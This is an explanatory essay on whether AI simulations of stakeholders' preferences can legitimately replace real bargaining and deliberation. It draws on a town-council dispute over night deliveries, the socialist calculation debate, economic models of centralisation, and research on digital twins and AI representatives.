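# Can AI simulation of stakeholders' preferences legitimately replace actual bargaining and deliberation?

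## What is being replaced, and by what

AI systems can estimate how a given person would answer a question, what terms two parties would settle on, and how a discussion among strangers would end. These estimates cost much less than the negotiations and public meetings they imitate, and some governments and companies already use them to guess how people will react to a plan. Whether they could also replace negotiation and discussion is a question for economics, democratic theory, and AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems act as people intend.

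A town council might have to decide whether to lift its overnight ban on lorries in the main shopping street. The shops want night deliveries because the roads are empty, drivers can park at the door, and the shelves are full by opening time. Many of the people who live above and behind the shops object because engines and reversing alarms would keep them awake.

Suppose the council leaves shops and residents to settle it between them. The shopkeepers offer to pay for better windows, the residents want Sundays free as well, and somebody threatens to walk out. This is actual bargaining, in which real parties exchange offers, each free to refuse, until they agree or break off. Nobody has to justify an offer. The force of a refusal comes from the disagreement point, which is what each party gets if they don't agree. In this case it is the existing ban, which suits the residents well enough that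 they can wait.

Or the council hands the matter to a citizens' panel, a few dozen townspeople it picks by lottery. Over several days they listen to shopkeepers, residents, a haulier and perhaps a noise engineer, argue among themselves, and write a recommendation. Deliberation means real people exchanging reasons about a common decision and being able to change their minds. According to Weinberg (2026), in *Realizing the Potential Gains of AI-Enabled Deliberative Democracy*, participants need relevant information and a roughly equal chance to speak and be heard, and they should aim at the common good rather than strategic advantage. A bargainer has no such obligation. A panel's output also differs from a survey's. According to a 2020 report by Chwalisz and Česnulaitytė for the OECD, an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy countries, a panel delivers one collective and considered view,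 while other forms of participation deliver many individual ones.

Bargaining or deliberation may end in a vote, which counts choices among options already written down. Bargaining, deliberation and voting are all forms of value aggregation, which combines many people's differing values or preferences into one decision, rule or target for an AI system. A clerk who applies a formula to questionnaires is also aggregating values.

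The remaining route needs no meeting. A council officer gives an AI system the letters residents sent in during past planning disputes, the shops' delivery records and some survey answers, and asks what the parties would have agreed or what a panel would have recommended. The system produces a proposal that allows deliveries by quiet electric van until eleven, with none later and none on Sundays. A simulated agreement is the result when a system computes what the parties would have agreed to, without their meeting. It may match word for word the deal that shops and residents would have signed, but none of them has signed anything.

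### The same problem inside an AI system

Developers face the town's problem whenever one AI system has to serve people who disagree. They commonly train chatbots with reinforcement learning from human feedback. Human annotators compare pairs of answers and mark the better one, a reward model learns to predict their verdicts as a score, and the developer trains the chatbot to produce answers that score highly. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, point out that this method treats conflicting verdicts as noise around a shared truth. When annotators really do disagree, fitting a single score to all their verdicts is in effect a vote. The paper identifies the voting rule as the Borda count, which rates each option by how often people prefer it to a randomly drawn rival. The scores rank answers exactly as this rule would if comparisons are unlimited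 and the reward model can give any answer any score.

The choice of rule can change the result. Say a narrow majority of the town wants a total ban on night lorries, would accept deliveries until eleven, and likes all-night deliveries least. Everyone else puts the eleven o'clock limit first and the ban last. The ban wins a straight vote against the limit. But the limit wins under the Borda count, because everybody prefers it to all-night deliveries and nearly half the town prefers it to the ban. That may be the better outcome, but a developer who fits a reward model in the usual way is choosing broad acceptability over majority preference, probably without realising it.

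Aiming only at values that everybody shares doesn't avoid this. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026) argues that the overlap between people's preferences shrinks quickly as more people are included, until humanity as a whole shares effectively none, and concludes that alignment has to be a process of negotiation. Developers also can't always give each user a separate version, because a model's baseline safety rules, like the lorry ban, apply to everyone at once. For such cases, *AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge* (2026) calls for a fair procedure that turns conflicting preferences into a single decision.

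Practice is more modest. Some developers train their models on a "constitution", a written set of values, and *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (2026) observes that a company board may often deliberate and decide what goes into it. The paper proposes treating the choice as an election in which the candidates are values and the winning set becomes the constitution. An election needs voters, but a developer who can simulate them could skip asking real people to vote.

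### Four roles for AI

An AI system can mediate among people who are present. Shopkeepers and residents write down their views, the system drafts a joint statement, they criticise it, and it drafts another. The best-known example is the Habermas Machine. Participants in a large British study rated its statements above those of human mediators (Low, Duys and colleagues, *HABERMOLT*, 2026). *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026) reports that participants also found the statements more impartial, and describes using AI as a coach to help people put their own position into words before the group meets. An AI mediator replaces only the person chairing the discussion. Human attention limits its use, because participants must still read, write and come back.

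A preference model is a computer model that predicts the choices of a person or group from data about them, without their taking part. The council might use one to estimate how the tenant above the bakery would answer a questionnaire on night noise. It would still need a separate rule to combine the predicted answers.

A simulator of the whole process also produces the outcome. It may calculate a bargain directly, or it may run a simulated deliberation, a discussion among AI agents that each play a member of the public. *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (2026) separates two standards for judging such a discussion: whether it comes close to a balanced, inclusive exchange that responds to reasons, and whether it resembles real deliberation closely enough for its results to apply in real settings. Agents that argue more patiently than the people they represent would do well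 on the first standard but might be useless as a forecast. In the paper's own tests, agents produced reciprocal, reasoned and varied arguments even when their opinions did not reliably match those of the population they represented.

A delegated agent is an AI agent that a particular person has authorised to speak or bargain for them, and whose acts that person can inspect and correct. Low and colleagues built Habermolt, a platform that runs on such agents. A tenant's delegated agent could use the same software as a preference model of her, trained on the same facts. But she chose the agent and can overrule it, whereas Low and colleagues note that people represented in an ordinary simulation cannot see, sanction or correct what it attributes to them.

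### Advice, provisional decisions and binding ones

Much depends on how the council then uses the output, "vans until eleven". It might treat it as advice, to be considered along with the noise measurements and the letters. It might adopt the limit provisionally, to take effect in a month unless shops or residents object, in which case the council holds a real meeting. Or the output might be binding, so that the limit becomes the rule because the system computed it.

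The harm a bad prediction does depends on how it is used. If it is advice, it misleads an officer who also has other evidence. If it is a provisional decision, residents have to notice the error and find time to complain before the deadline, which those with the least time are most likely to miss. If it is binding, residents have no ordinary way to correct it.

Real panels are usually advisory too. In the vast majority of the cases that Chwalisz and Česnulaitytė collected, the panel gave advice and the public authority answered for the decision. In the 55 cases with data on what happened next, authorities carried out more than half of the recommendations 76% of the time and none 11% of the time. A simulation that gives advice should therefore be compared with a panel that gives advice, and objections to government by machine don't automatically apply to the simulation. But the simulation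 may not remain advisory. eWEEK's *The Quiet Rise of Synthetic Public Opinion in Government* (2025) warns that AI systems could drift into becoming the default decision-makers because they are convenient. An official who already has a plausible answer from a simulation will find it harder to justify paying for a meeting.

### Why replacement tempts

A citizens' assembly in Britain costs an estimated £150,000 to £750,000 and brings together 50 to 250 people, according to *How much does a citizens' assembly cost?*, a guide from Involve, a British charity that promotes public participation. Involve's *Frequently asked questions* puts participant costs alone at £20,000 to £30,000 for a local assembly of about 50 people meeting for 32 hours. By contrast, *MetaPersona* (2026) presents a method for building simulated populations from published social science, in which constructing the personas costs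 less than $0.50 per task, however large the population.

Deliberation also takes a long time. The processes in the OECD report averaged 3.7 full days of meetings spread over 6.6 weeks, and about half of those with known preparation times needed twelve weeks or more before the first meeting. Full citizens' assemblies, of which the OECD counted six, averaged 18.8 days of meetings over 47 weeks. Governments often don't have time even for a poll. Ben Warner, a former Downing Street adviser, recalls in Government Transformation's *Permission to go* that when officials lacked survey data on a policy, the reason given was always that there was no time to get it. His account is easy to believe, although he now sells simulated audiences and so has an interest in making this complaint.

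When a decision affects a single street, the realistic alternative to a simulation is often a town officer with a dozen angry emails, rather than a panel. Anyone who defends real deliberation over simulation has to consider how rarely deliberation would take place.

Open invitations to take part draw disproportionately on people who are older, male, well educated, affluent, white and urban, as Chwalisz and Česnulaitytė report from earlier research. Weinberg adds distance, disability, care duties and minority languages as barriers. A nurse who works nights and sleeps during the day, when the street is loudest, may care more about lorries than anyone at the meeting, but she has no free evenings to attend. Choosing panel members by lottery helps, though organisers paid participants or covered their costs in only 57% of cases. Even a good lottery selects only a few dozen people out of thousands,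 whereas a simulation can include the nurse and all her neighbours.

However, a simulation needs evidence of people's views, and those who don't attend meetings may not have left much elsewhere. *MetaPersona* itself recommends care with groups for which the underlying evidence is limited.

### Synthetic opinion in use

GovTech Singapore, the government's technology agency, has built Echo, an app for officials who are about to announce a policy. An official pastes in the draft, and AI personas grounded in transcripts of real focus groups respond to it. The agency's *Before It Goes Public*, published in September 2026, describes a trial on a sample Budget announcement of a $2 billion top-up to a scheme that shares the cost of raising low wages. The persona of a small-business owner objected to cost, regulation and staffing. Another, the "critical intellectual", asked what would change structurally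 once the three years of funding ran out, a question about the policy rather than its wording. The agency allows Echo only an advisory role. It says the personas supply hypotheses, do not represent public opinion, and should lead to sharper focus groups, not fewer.

The polling company Gallup is testing something closer to a substitute for respondents. In autumn 2025, it began in-depth interviews with about 1,000 members of its American panel. Working with Simile, a company founded by Stanford researchers, it has turned these interviews into agents that predict how people would answer new questions. Marlar and Ritter, in *Gallup Begins Research on Simulated Responses*, call the early results close enough to human answers to justify continuing, at least for questions near the topics of the interviews. They also rule out using the agents for Gallup's published population estimates. Simile's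 *The Simulation Company* goes further, claiming that leading companies already use Simile's simulated people to rehearse earnings calls, model litigation outcomes and test policy changes.

*Exact Synthetic Populations for Scalable Societal and Market Modeling* (2025) presents Pollitics, a polling platform whose developers openly say that it "replaces human survey panels" with artificial individuals generated from official statistics. Pollitics questions each individual separately and adds up the answers, with no exchange of reasons or offers, so it replaces a poll rather than bargaining or deliberation.

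### Three questions for the council

Before the council let a system settle night deliveries, it would need to know whether the prediction is accurate. Smith and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?*, a Pew Research Center study, found that synthetic surveys estimate public opinion poorly, with especially large errors for some groups, including Republicans and Black adults. Predicting how a negotiation would end is a different task from predicting answers to opinion questions, and possibly a harder one.

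Better models may reduce those errors, which makes it more important to ask whether real exchange creates something that no prediction contains. Economists argued about a version of this question in the socialist calculation debate, over whether a central planner could gather knowledge scattered among millions of people. *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* calls deliberation "revelatory" because it brings out the arguments and evidence behind a disagreement. For example, a resident may not realize until the third hour of a meeting that she can sleep through engines and that only the reversing alarm wakes her, so none of her earlier letters mention it.

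Even a perfect prediction might not carry authority. Legitimacy is the right to decide for others, which differs from perceived legitimacy, people's belief that the decider has that right. A simulated agreement offers the council hypothetical consent, which people did not give but would have given under stated conditions. The resident might accept that she would have agreed to vans until eleven and still want to know who was entitled to agree on her behalf.

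## Whether dispersed knowledge can be collected

An officer who gives an AI system old letters, delivery records and survey answers assumes that everything relevant to night deliveries is in those files or follows from them. Economists argued over the same assumption about whole economies for much of the twentieth century, in the socialist calculation debate. The facts a planner needs are dispersed knowledge, meaning many people each hold a small part of them.

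### Prices without markets

The Austrian economist Ludwig von Mises began the debate in *Economic Calculation in the Socialist Commonwealth* (1920). He imagined a state that owns every mine, factory and railway but lets people trade the consumer goods it gives them. Cigars still have a price because smokers can swap them for cigarettes, but nobody can buy or sell a blast furnace, so it has no price. If this state considers building a railway, it has to weigh cheaper transport against the labour, iron, coal and machines the line would use up. Its planners can count each of these in its own unit, but they can't add hours of labour to tons of iron. A private company can add them up in money, using prices that exist because rival buyers bid for the same iron.

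Boettke, Candela and Truitt (2024), in *The Socialist Calculation Debate*, set out the argument that without private ownership of the means of production there is no market for them, and therefore no prices that reflect their scarcity. Without such prices, planners cannot tell which technically possible projects are worth their cost.

Mises thought that some things worth having don't need a price. Someone planning a waterworks can't enter the beauty of the waterfall in the accounts, but people can judge directly how much they care about it, and he thought this made such things easier to take into account. Residents likewise value a night's sleep for itself and not as an input to something else, so the council doesn't face the railway problem. But it still can't compare one person's valuation directly with another's, a difficulty Mises also noticed. He held that valuations become comparable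 only in exchange, when people trade and a price emerges.

Socialist economists agreed that planners need prices but replied that planners could find them without a real market in capital goods. Vilfredo Pareto and Enrico Barone had already shown how to write the equilibrium of a socialist economy as a set of simultaneous equations with prices as the unknowns. Friedrich Hayek and Lionel Robbins objected that nobody could solve thousands of equations in practice. In 1936 the Polish economist Oskar Lange answered that a planning board could find the prices by trial and error instead. The board would announce initial prices, which could be arbitrary, then raise the price of whatever ran short and lower the price of whatever piled up until supply matched demand.

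In *Statics and Dynamics in Socialist Economics* (1937), Abba Lerner proposed that plant managers produce up to the point where price equals marginal cost, the cost of making one more unit. A manager who follows this rule needs to know only the prices and his own plant. Lerner thought a workable system should give each official only a manageable number of things to consider, and he criticised schemes in which the planners must solve all the equations before anyone can decide anything.

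Lange and Lerner therefore left much knowledge with the people who held it. In Lange's scheme, the board learns from what real customers buy. The board is more like a council that adopts a predicted settlement provisionally and waits for objections than one that makes the prediction binding.

### The person on the spot

Hayek (1945), in *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, shifted the argument from calculation to knowledge. He wrote that if planners had all the relevant information and a given set of preferences, the rest would be pure logic, but the information exists only as "dispersed bits of incomplete and frequently contradictory knowledge". His examples include a machine that stands idle part of the day, a surplus stock that could cover an interruption in supply, and a cargo ship about to sail half empty. He counted people's wants as part of this knowledge, along with their resources,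 because resources serve "ends whose relative importance only these individuals know".

He argued that a central authority could not get this knowledge from statistics, because statisticians have to group together things that differ in location, quality and other particulars, and those differences may determine the right decision. The council's files may list two flats above shops as the same kind of household, although only one has its bedroom over the loading bay.

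Prices carry knowledge differently, because people can respond to a price without knowing why it changed. If a source of tin fails, or somebody finds a new use for the metal, the price rises and users of tin economise in either case. Demand then rises for substitutes, and for substitutes for those. Tens of thousands of people adjust in roughly the right direction, though only a handful know the cause.

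Hayek concluded that decisions should mostly go to the person on the spot, but his exact claim was a little weaker. He wrote that society can use someone's local knowledge only if it leaves the decision to that person or makes it with his active cooperation. Attending a meeting or bargaining over terms counts as active cooperation, but having a computer draw conclusions from someone's old letters does not.

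Some local knowledge is easy to state. A shopkeeper could tell the council in one sentence that her freezer failed this morning, if anyone asked in time. Other local knowledge is tacit, meaning that people know how to do or judge something but cannot fully put it into words. A baker feels when dough is ready. A tenant may know at once that a noise is unbearable but be unable to say how it differs from one she sleeps through. Asking people sooner or more often helps to collect knowledge they can state, but it helps much less with tacit knowledge.

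### Volume, transmission and discovery

The debate mixed together three obstacles that computers affect very differently. There may be too much data for anyone to process. The data may exist in people's heads but be impossible to transmit. Or the data may not exist yet, because people work out what they want or what is possible only by dealing with each other.

The sheer number of decisions was a serious obstacle for actual planners. Yuri Maltsev, who had worked at the Soviet Academy of Sciences, wrote in his foreword to the 1990 edition of Mises's essay that Soviet officials had to set about 22 million prices, 460,000 pay rates, and more than 90 million work quotas. He also repeated a joke by the economist Nikolai Fedorenko, that even with computers, planners would need 30,000 years to finish a complete and consistent plan for a single year.

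Lange thought computers had already solved the problem. In his 1967 essay *The Computer and the Market*, he wrote that his answer to Hayek and Robbins would now be "so what's the trouble?", since an electronic computer could solve the equations in less than a second. He saw the market, with its slow rounds of adjustment, as a pre-electronic computing device. But he conceded that some economic processes were too complex for any computer of the time, and that the actual working of the market still had to confirm the computer's forecasts. Faster machines have reduced the complexity problem but not the need for confirmation, because somebody still has to supply the right numbers for the equations.

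Present-day defenders of computerised planning have a strong case that computers can handle the volume of information involved. Cottrell and Cockshott (1993), in *Calculation, Complexity And Planning*, point out that Mises based part of his argument on the limits of a single human mind, so a machine without those limits is a fair reply. They propose measuring costs in hours of labour and using algorithms that let consumers' choices steer production, which they judged feasible on the hardware of 1993. They also question whether a planner needs a common unit. A butterfly, for example, chooses among wing movements that use different amounts of energy and bring it nearer to different flowers, and its nervous system does this without reducing everything to one number.

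Their opponents reply that the equations can't be set up in the first place. Don Lavoie made this argument in 1985, in a history of the debate that presents Mises and Hayek as concerned all along with adjustment to change rather than the size of the calculation. On that reading, computing speed is irrelevant. Cottrell and Cockshott reject it, and *Against Hayek* (Cockshott and Cottrell 2007) discusses the information that prices lose. This point has some merit. A manufacturer can learn from the price of tin that he should use less of it, but not whether the shortage will last a week or ten years, which he would want to know before redesigning a product.

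Much of the technical work on planning, however, begins after the hard part of value aggregation is done. Cockshott's *Application of Artificial Intelligence Techniques to Economic Planning* assumes that the authorities already have a list of desired outputs and sets aside how they arrived at it. That is a reasonable way to isolate a computing problem, but for a council deciding about lorries, or a company deciding what values to build into a chatbot, arriving at the list is most of the problem.

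Defenders have a better example in large firms, which plan enormous operations without internal markets. Walmart began linking its stores to headquarters by satellite in 1987, and its central managers came to decide what each store stocked and how much. Much of what Hayek thought only a local trader could know, including surplus stocks and half-empty journeys, is now routine data. But Walmart's planners know demand from what customers actually buy, so their centralised decisions still depend on people making their own choices.

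Faster computers also can't supply data that don't exist yet. *The Algorithmic Calculation Problem* (2026) argues that AI models compress patterns from market data and lack the valuations that only competitive bidding reveals. This is in line with Hayek's later account of competition as a process of discovery. AI might make the most difference to the transmission of knowledge, because a system that learns from examples may pick up what people know without their having to explain it.

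### A model of when the centre should decide

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025) model this possibility formally in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*. One of their examples is a café chain with a headquarters and two local managers. All three can put in effort that no contract can specify in advance, such as learning what the neighbourhood likes to eat. The question is who should own the cafés and their ovens, since the owner decides whatever the contract leaves open. The parties put in their effort before they divide the proceeds, so each works harder the more of the return they expect to keep.

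They divide the proceeds by the Shapley value, which pays each party the average of what it adds over every order in which the three could join the business. Because the managers can't do business with each other without headquarters, half of a manager's reward depends on what her effort is worth when she stands alone, a sixth on what it is worth with headquarters but without the other manager, and a third on what it is worth when all three take part.

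The coordination gain, λ, is the factor by which a manager's extra effort becomes more valuable when headquarters directs the cafés together. It is at least 1. Local autonomy, α, is the fraction of that effort's value she could realise without headquarters. It ranges from 0 to 1.

Set the value of a little extra effort at 1 when she works with headquarters and only her own café is available. If she owns the café, the sixth contributes 1/6 and the half contributes α/2. If headquarters owns both cafés, she can do nothing alone, so the half contributes nothing, but the sixth grows to λ/6. The remaining third is the same either way. Central ownership therefore gives her the stronger incentive when λ/6 is greater than 1/6 + α/2. Multiplying by six gives the condition in Proposition 1:

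λ > 1 + 3α

Headquarters always has at least as much reason to make an effort when it owns the cafés, so central ownership produces the larger total whenever this condition holds. With α = 0.2 the threshold is 1.6, so coordination must make a manager's effort at least 60% more valuable. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, because central ownership can also produce the larger total below the threshold if headquarters' effort matters much more than the managers'.

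Proposition 2 adds Hayek's objection. Suppose a café is worthless without its manager's knowledge of the neighbourhood, and she cannot pass that knowledge on. When headquarters deals with one manager, owning the other café gives it no advantage, because the person who knows how to run that café is absent. The coordination gain therefore disappears. Headquarters has the same incentive under either arrangement, but each manager has a stronger one if she owns her café, so local ownership is better however large λ is.

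AI becomes relevant when software can extract the manager's knowledge from sales records, transcripts or traces of how skilled people work. Headquarters can then own both the knowledge and the oven, and the condition λ > 1 + 3α applies again. In the 1980s, before modern AI, Mrs. Fields Cookies already ran its shops from a central expert system that told staff when to mix dough, bake and hand out free samples. "We have removed the decision-making process from the store level," said Debbi Fields, the company's co-founder.

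Proposition 3 deals with volume. There are now N managers, and headquarters can process only K of their cafés. Assuming the managers are alike, central ownership wins if

λ > (N/K) × (1 + α(N + 1)/(N − 1))

With ten cafés and α = 0.2, the bracket is about 1.24. If headquarters can keep track of only two cafés, N/K is 5 and the threshold is about 6.2, so coordination would have to make a manager's effort more than six times as valuable. At K = 5 the threshold is about 2.5. At K = 10 it is about 1.24, so a gain of 25% is enough. The threshold falls because headquarters can use more of what the managers know, not because the managers have become worse at their jobs.

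But better processing helps only if the knowledge has been transferred. If Proposition 2 applies, raising K from two to ten changes nothing. In the model, knowledge is also either fully transferable or not transferable at all, whereas software usually captures part of what a manager knows. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig do not estimate λ or α for any real organisation, but they point to rising concentration in American retail, where the four largest firms' share rose from under 15% in the 1970s to over 40%. That fits their prediction, but many other things changed in retail over those decades.

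Their most important reservations concern preferences, which they say machines may never learn perfectly. They note that the predictive models behind digital platforms do worse when tastes are highly idiosyncratic, though they expect such cases to become rarer as AI improves. This may be good enough for a shop, where errors about ice cream largely even out across customers. But being right about ninety-nine households doesn't make up for an error that keeps the nurse who works nights awake, and the council most needed to hear about unusual households like hers.

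### Knowledge can also flow outwards

*Artificial intelligence and decentralization*, Goldfarb's published comment on the model, argues that AI could just as well push decisions away from the centre. A franchise's headquarters has plenty of its own tacit knowledge, for example about marketing and supply chains, while much of what a local manager does is already written down in the franchise manual. If AI makes the knowledge at headquarters transferable, a restaurant owner can forecast demand and manage stock without belonging to a chain. Goldfarb adds that one person with AI may be able to do the work of a department, and that the technology may spread quickly to almost everyone. He also questions drawing conclusions about Hayek and socialism from a model of the firm.

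Brynjolfsson and Hitzig anticipate part of this. They accept that knowledge can move outwards from the centre, but argue that it keeps its advantage when coordination gains are large and local autonomy is low. Which effect is stronger will vary by industry, and neither paper measures this.

For public decisions, Goldfarb's argument suggests that the same technology that lets the council guess what a tenant wants could make her a much better negotiator, though simulation tends to crowd out this use. The council's traffic model and noise calculations are central knowledge too. With a capable assistant, she could check them, try out a different delivery schedule and bring a counter-proposal to the meeting.

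### What the measures leave out

Karadimas (2023), in *The Epistemic Impossibility of Economic Calculation*, argues that no technology could fully transfer local knowledge to the centre. He first examines measures that officials already use to estimate what people want. One is the quality-adjusted life year (QALY), which multiplies years of life by a health score from 0 (death) to 1 (perfect health). A year in which a professional footballer is well except for an injury that stops him playing might count as 0.7. A European research project asked 1,361 people in Belgium, France, Italy and Britain to value combinations of health and time, and found that their answers differed significantly from what the formula implied.

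Prices don't guarantee access to local knowledge either. Thousands of estate agents compete in the United States, yet their commission stayed at 6%. Karadimas cites evidence that agents kept it there by refusing to work with anyone who charged less. The agents knew why the commission stayed at 6%, but an outsider who interpreted it using the standard theory of competition would misunderstand the market.

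Applying this to AI, Karadimas argues that a system might record an enormous number of local events, but planners would need a theory to interpret them and would leave out the events that fit no theory. Even if a theory explained every record, planners would have access only to the records, whereas people on the spot observe the events themselves. He gives the same answer to *The People's Republic of Walmart* (2019), in which Leigh Phillips and Michal Rozworski treat corporate planning as evidence that a whole economy could be planned. Managers at a company ask for data about their own shelves and know how to read them, he replies, but a government that asks about every part of society lacks that familiarity.

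The conclusion is weaker than the evidence offered for it. The QALY study counts against using a fixed formula, but a preference model could instead be fitted to the answers those 1,361 people gave, including the ones that make no sense under the formula. A model can also predict what people want without a theory of why they want it, although without a theory it is harder to know when the prediction will fail. The appeal to direct observation rules out too much, because no group could decide anything together if second-hand knowledge were never good enough. A shopkeeper knows how her neighbour sleeps because he tells her, and a citizens' panel learns such things in the same way.

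A more modest claim still holds. Whoever designs a measure decides beforehand what it will record, and often only the people affected can see what is missing. If the council's survey asks about engine noise, the council will learn little about reversing alarms from the answers, however sophisticated the system that analyses them.

### From markets to public decisions

Hayek's argument applies fairly directly to preferences that are local, changeable or tacit. Suppose the tenant above the bakery had a baby last month, and the greengrocer's drivers unload at the front because the back door is too narrow for the new trolleys. Neither fact was in last year's planning letters, and the labels "household with child" and "food retailer" would not convey what matters about them. The argument applies much less to questions on which people's views are stable and often recorded, such as whether they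 would like lower parking charges. How well models predict individuals is an empirical question.

The case for deciding centrally is stronger for a common rule than for a café. No household can have a quiet street by itself, so α is close to zero, and at zero Proposition 1 requires only that λ be greater than 1. Since everybody on the street has to live under one rule, there is nearly always something to gain from coordination. If the café model is any guide, almost everything then depends on whether the residents' knowledge can reach the council. The decision can't be left to the person on the spot, because there are several hundred such people and they disagree. The remaining option in Hayek's formula is a decision made with their active cooperation.

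The council can sometimes reduce what it needs to know. For example, it could limit noise at bedroom windows and let each shop work out how to comply, with electric vans, rubber-wheeled trolleys or earlier closing. It would then need to know far less about vans and loading bays, but it would still have to find out what limit the residents could live with.

Hayek's argument against planners is weaker when used to defend deliberation, because he compared planners with the price system, and votes and panels have no prices either. A ballot paper records which option a resident prefers, but not how strongly or why. A panel hears reasons, but only from a few dozen members and the witnesses they call, over a few days. If the tenant above the bakery is neither a member nor a witness, the panel misses what she knows and may have less information about her than an AI system given her letters. Real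 deliberation has one advantage here, because a witness can volunteer something nobody thought to ask about. An AI system could give the tenant the same chance by interviewing her, but it would then be consulting her rather than simulating her.

Bargaining is closer to a market than a panel or a vote is. When the shops offer to pay for better windows, the size of the offer indicates what night deliveries are worth to them, and they needn't explain their freezers or staff rotas. The signal is distorted because the offer also reflects what they can afford. Still, Hayek's argument is a stronger defence of bargaining than of panels or votes. Panels, votes and simulations all lose knowledge, and a simulation will sometimes lose less than a panel or a vote.

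Even a complete transfer of knowledge would not settle who should decide. In a 2023 essay for Project Syndicate, Daron Acemoglu calls AI planning only a superficial answer to Hayek, partly because Hayek was concerned with creating information as well as using it. Acemoglu worries more about power. He writes that Stalin had enough information and used it to extract as much grain as he could, and that this, rather than miscalculation, caused the famine that killed five million Ukrainians in the early 1930s. Acemoglu adds that AI may centralise information if a large share of humanity comes to rely on the same model.

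Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's propositions are about efficiency. They compare the total surplus under different owners and do not address who has the right to decide. The two economists acknowledge that law and social norms determine which arrangements are legitimate, and that people may still want a human judge to pass sentence even if a machine could do it as well. Their model also begins with headquarters and the managers agreeing on who will own the cafés, before anyone invests or bakes anything.

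## Predicting what each person wants

Before the council can compute what people on the street would agree to, it needs to estimate what each of them wants. Most recent preference models use a large language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots, and differ mainly in what data their builders give it.

### Labels, interviews and past choices

Demographic labels are the easiest input to collect. The council writes a short description of the tenant above the bakery (woman, 34, renting, works in a school), adds the question about night deliveries, and asks the language model to answer as she would. The model can draw only on patterns in its training text about people who fit that description, so two tenants with the same labels get the same prediction, apart from some randomness.

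Interviews provide more information about each person. *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024), the study behind the company Simile, modelled 1,052 people from long interviews about their lives. The language model receives a person's transcript with each new question and predicts their answer.

Su, Liu and Hu (2026), in *What a One-Hour Interview Does Not Tell an LLM About You*, used a shorter procedure. An AI interviewer asks ten open questions, each on a different psychological domain. It then asks three to five follow-ups about anything unclear, inconsistent or emotionally charged, quoting the participant. A second model uses the transcript to predict the participant's answer to a new question, and gives a short rationale, up to two supporting quotations and a confidence label.

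Fine-tuning trains the language model itself on people's recorded choices. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (Gudiño-Rosero, 2026) uses choices that volunteers made during Brazil's 2022 presidential election between pairs of policies from the two main candidates' programmes. Each training example contains a description of a volunteer (age, sex, education, location, politics), the two policies, and the one the volunteer picked. Language models tend to favour an option because of its position, so every pair appears in both orders. Training adjusts about 12% of the model's parameters to make it more likely to reproduce the recorded choices. Given a new description and a new pair, the model then outputs one of the two policies.

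### The charity that let models vote

A system can learn people's preferences from their choices without a language model. In *WeBuildAI*, Lee, Kusbit and colleagues (2019) worked with 412 Food Rescue, a Pittsburgh charity that passes surplus food from shops to pantries and shelters. Its dispatchers picked the recipients by hand, sometimes for more than a hundred donations a day, and often chose whichever was convenient. A fifth of the recipient organisations got 70% of the donations.

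The researchers recruited 23 donors, recipients, volunteers and staff. Each compared 40 to 50 pairs of invented recipients that differed in travel time, local poverty, weeks since the last donation and a few other features. The researchers used these choices to estimate how much weight each person gave each feature. Each person's model scores a recipient by the weighted sum of its features, so it can rank hundreds of organisations the person has never considered. For each donation, every participant's model ranks all the recipients, the Borda count combines the rankings, and a human dispatcher chooses from the top twelve.

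Participants wanted unequal votes, on average giving the charity's staff 46% of the voting power, recipient organisations 24%, volunteers 19% and donors 11%. The people who would eat the food had no models of their own, so staff at the recipient organisations represented them.

On 50 new comparisons, the learned models matched their owners' choices between 56% and 94% of the time. Participants could also write a scoring rule by hand, and five of the 15 who finished the process preferred their own rule to the learned model. One of the five, who ran a shelter and food pantry, wanted his rule to represent him even though it matched 76% of his answers and the model learned from his past choices matched 90%. He thought policy should follow from principles rather than case-by-case decisions.

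These models were close to being delegated agents, since each participant trained and inspected their own model and could retrain it. Participants also liked having a dispatcher make the final decision. A staff member mentioned things "the computer will never know", such as which recipient loves peaches and bakes them into pies. Hayek argued that central planners lack this kind of local knowledge.

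### What a stand-in has to get right

A model that votes for someone need not copy everything that person would say. Jarrett, Pîslar and colleagues (2025), in *Language Agents as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making*, define a good digital representative by its effect on the group's procedure: with the stand-in taking part, the procedure should lead to an equivalent outcome. They measure the failure to do so as

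max D(expected payoffs with the real people, expected payoffs with the stand-ins)

A payoff is how much a participant values the outcome, and D measures the gap between the two sets of payoffs. The maximum is taken over all the procedures and ways of valuing outcomes under consideration, and a perfect representative scores zero.

This is a looser standard than matching every answer, because some of what people say doesn't affect the result. The tenant's stand-in passes if the council would still adopt the same rule, even if it phrases her complaint clumsily or leaves out her remark about parking. But a stand-in with a high average match on separate answers can still produce the wrong outcome. In a procedure with several rounds, a small early error changes what everyone else responds to, and the errors can compound.

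To test the idea, Jarrett and colleagues used records from British experiments with the Habermas Machine, in which groups of three to five people worked towards a joint statement on a political question. They replaced only the participants' criticism of the AI mediator's first draft. The model that wrote the replacement was given the participant's real opinion on the question, which makes the task much easier than predicting someone's view from scratch. The records covered 1,662 discussions among 2,290 people, and the researchers kept 330 discussions for testing, whose participants and questions did not appear in the training data.

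One participant had warned that a severe wealth tax would drive rich people out of the country. The larger fine-tuned model raised the same reservation, but the smaller one agreed with the draft. When models without fine-tuning wrote the criticism, participants' estimated agreement with the final statement fell significantly. With fine-tuned models it fell little or not at all, even when the models replaced everyone in the group.

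The agreement scores are estimates, because another AI model supplied them and no participant read the new statements. The standard itself also has a weakness. When the researchers replaced one person's criticism, the final statement stayed about equally close to the original whichever model had written the replacement. They suspect that the mediator disregards outlying criticisms. If so, a stand-in can pass because the procedure would have ignored the person anyway. Even a careless model of the nurse who works nights would pass if the council's method discounts lone complaints. Jarrett and colleagues intend their representatives for testing procedures in simulation, and say they are not advocating them as substitutes for human accountability.

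### Digital twins and simple baselines

Companies and researchers often call a model of one particular person a digital twin. People don't always give the same answer when they are asked a question again, so a twin can't be expected to match every answer. Researchers often adjust for this by dividing the twin's accuracy by how consistently the person repeats their own answers on a retest. Park and colleagues retested people after two weeks and reported 85% by this measure on a large social survey. The revised version of their study reports 83% for twins built from interviews, 82% for twins built from surveys and 86% for twins built from both, compared with 74% for demographic labels alone.

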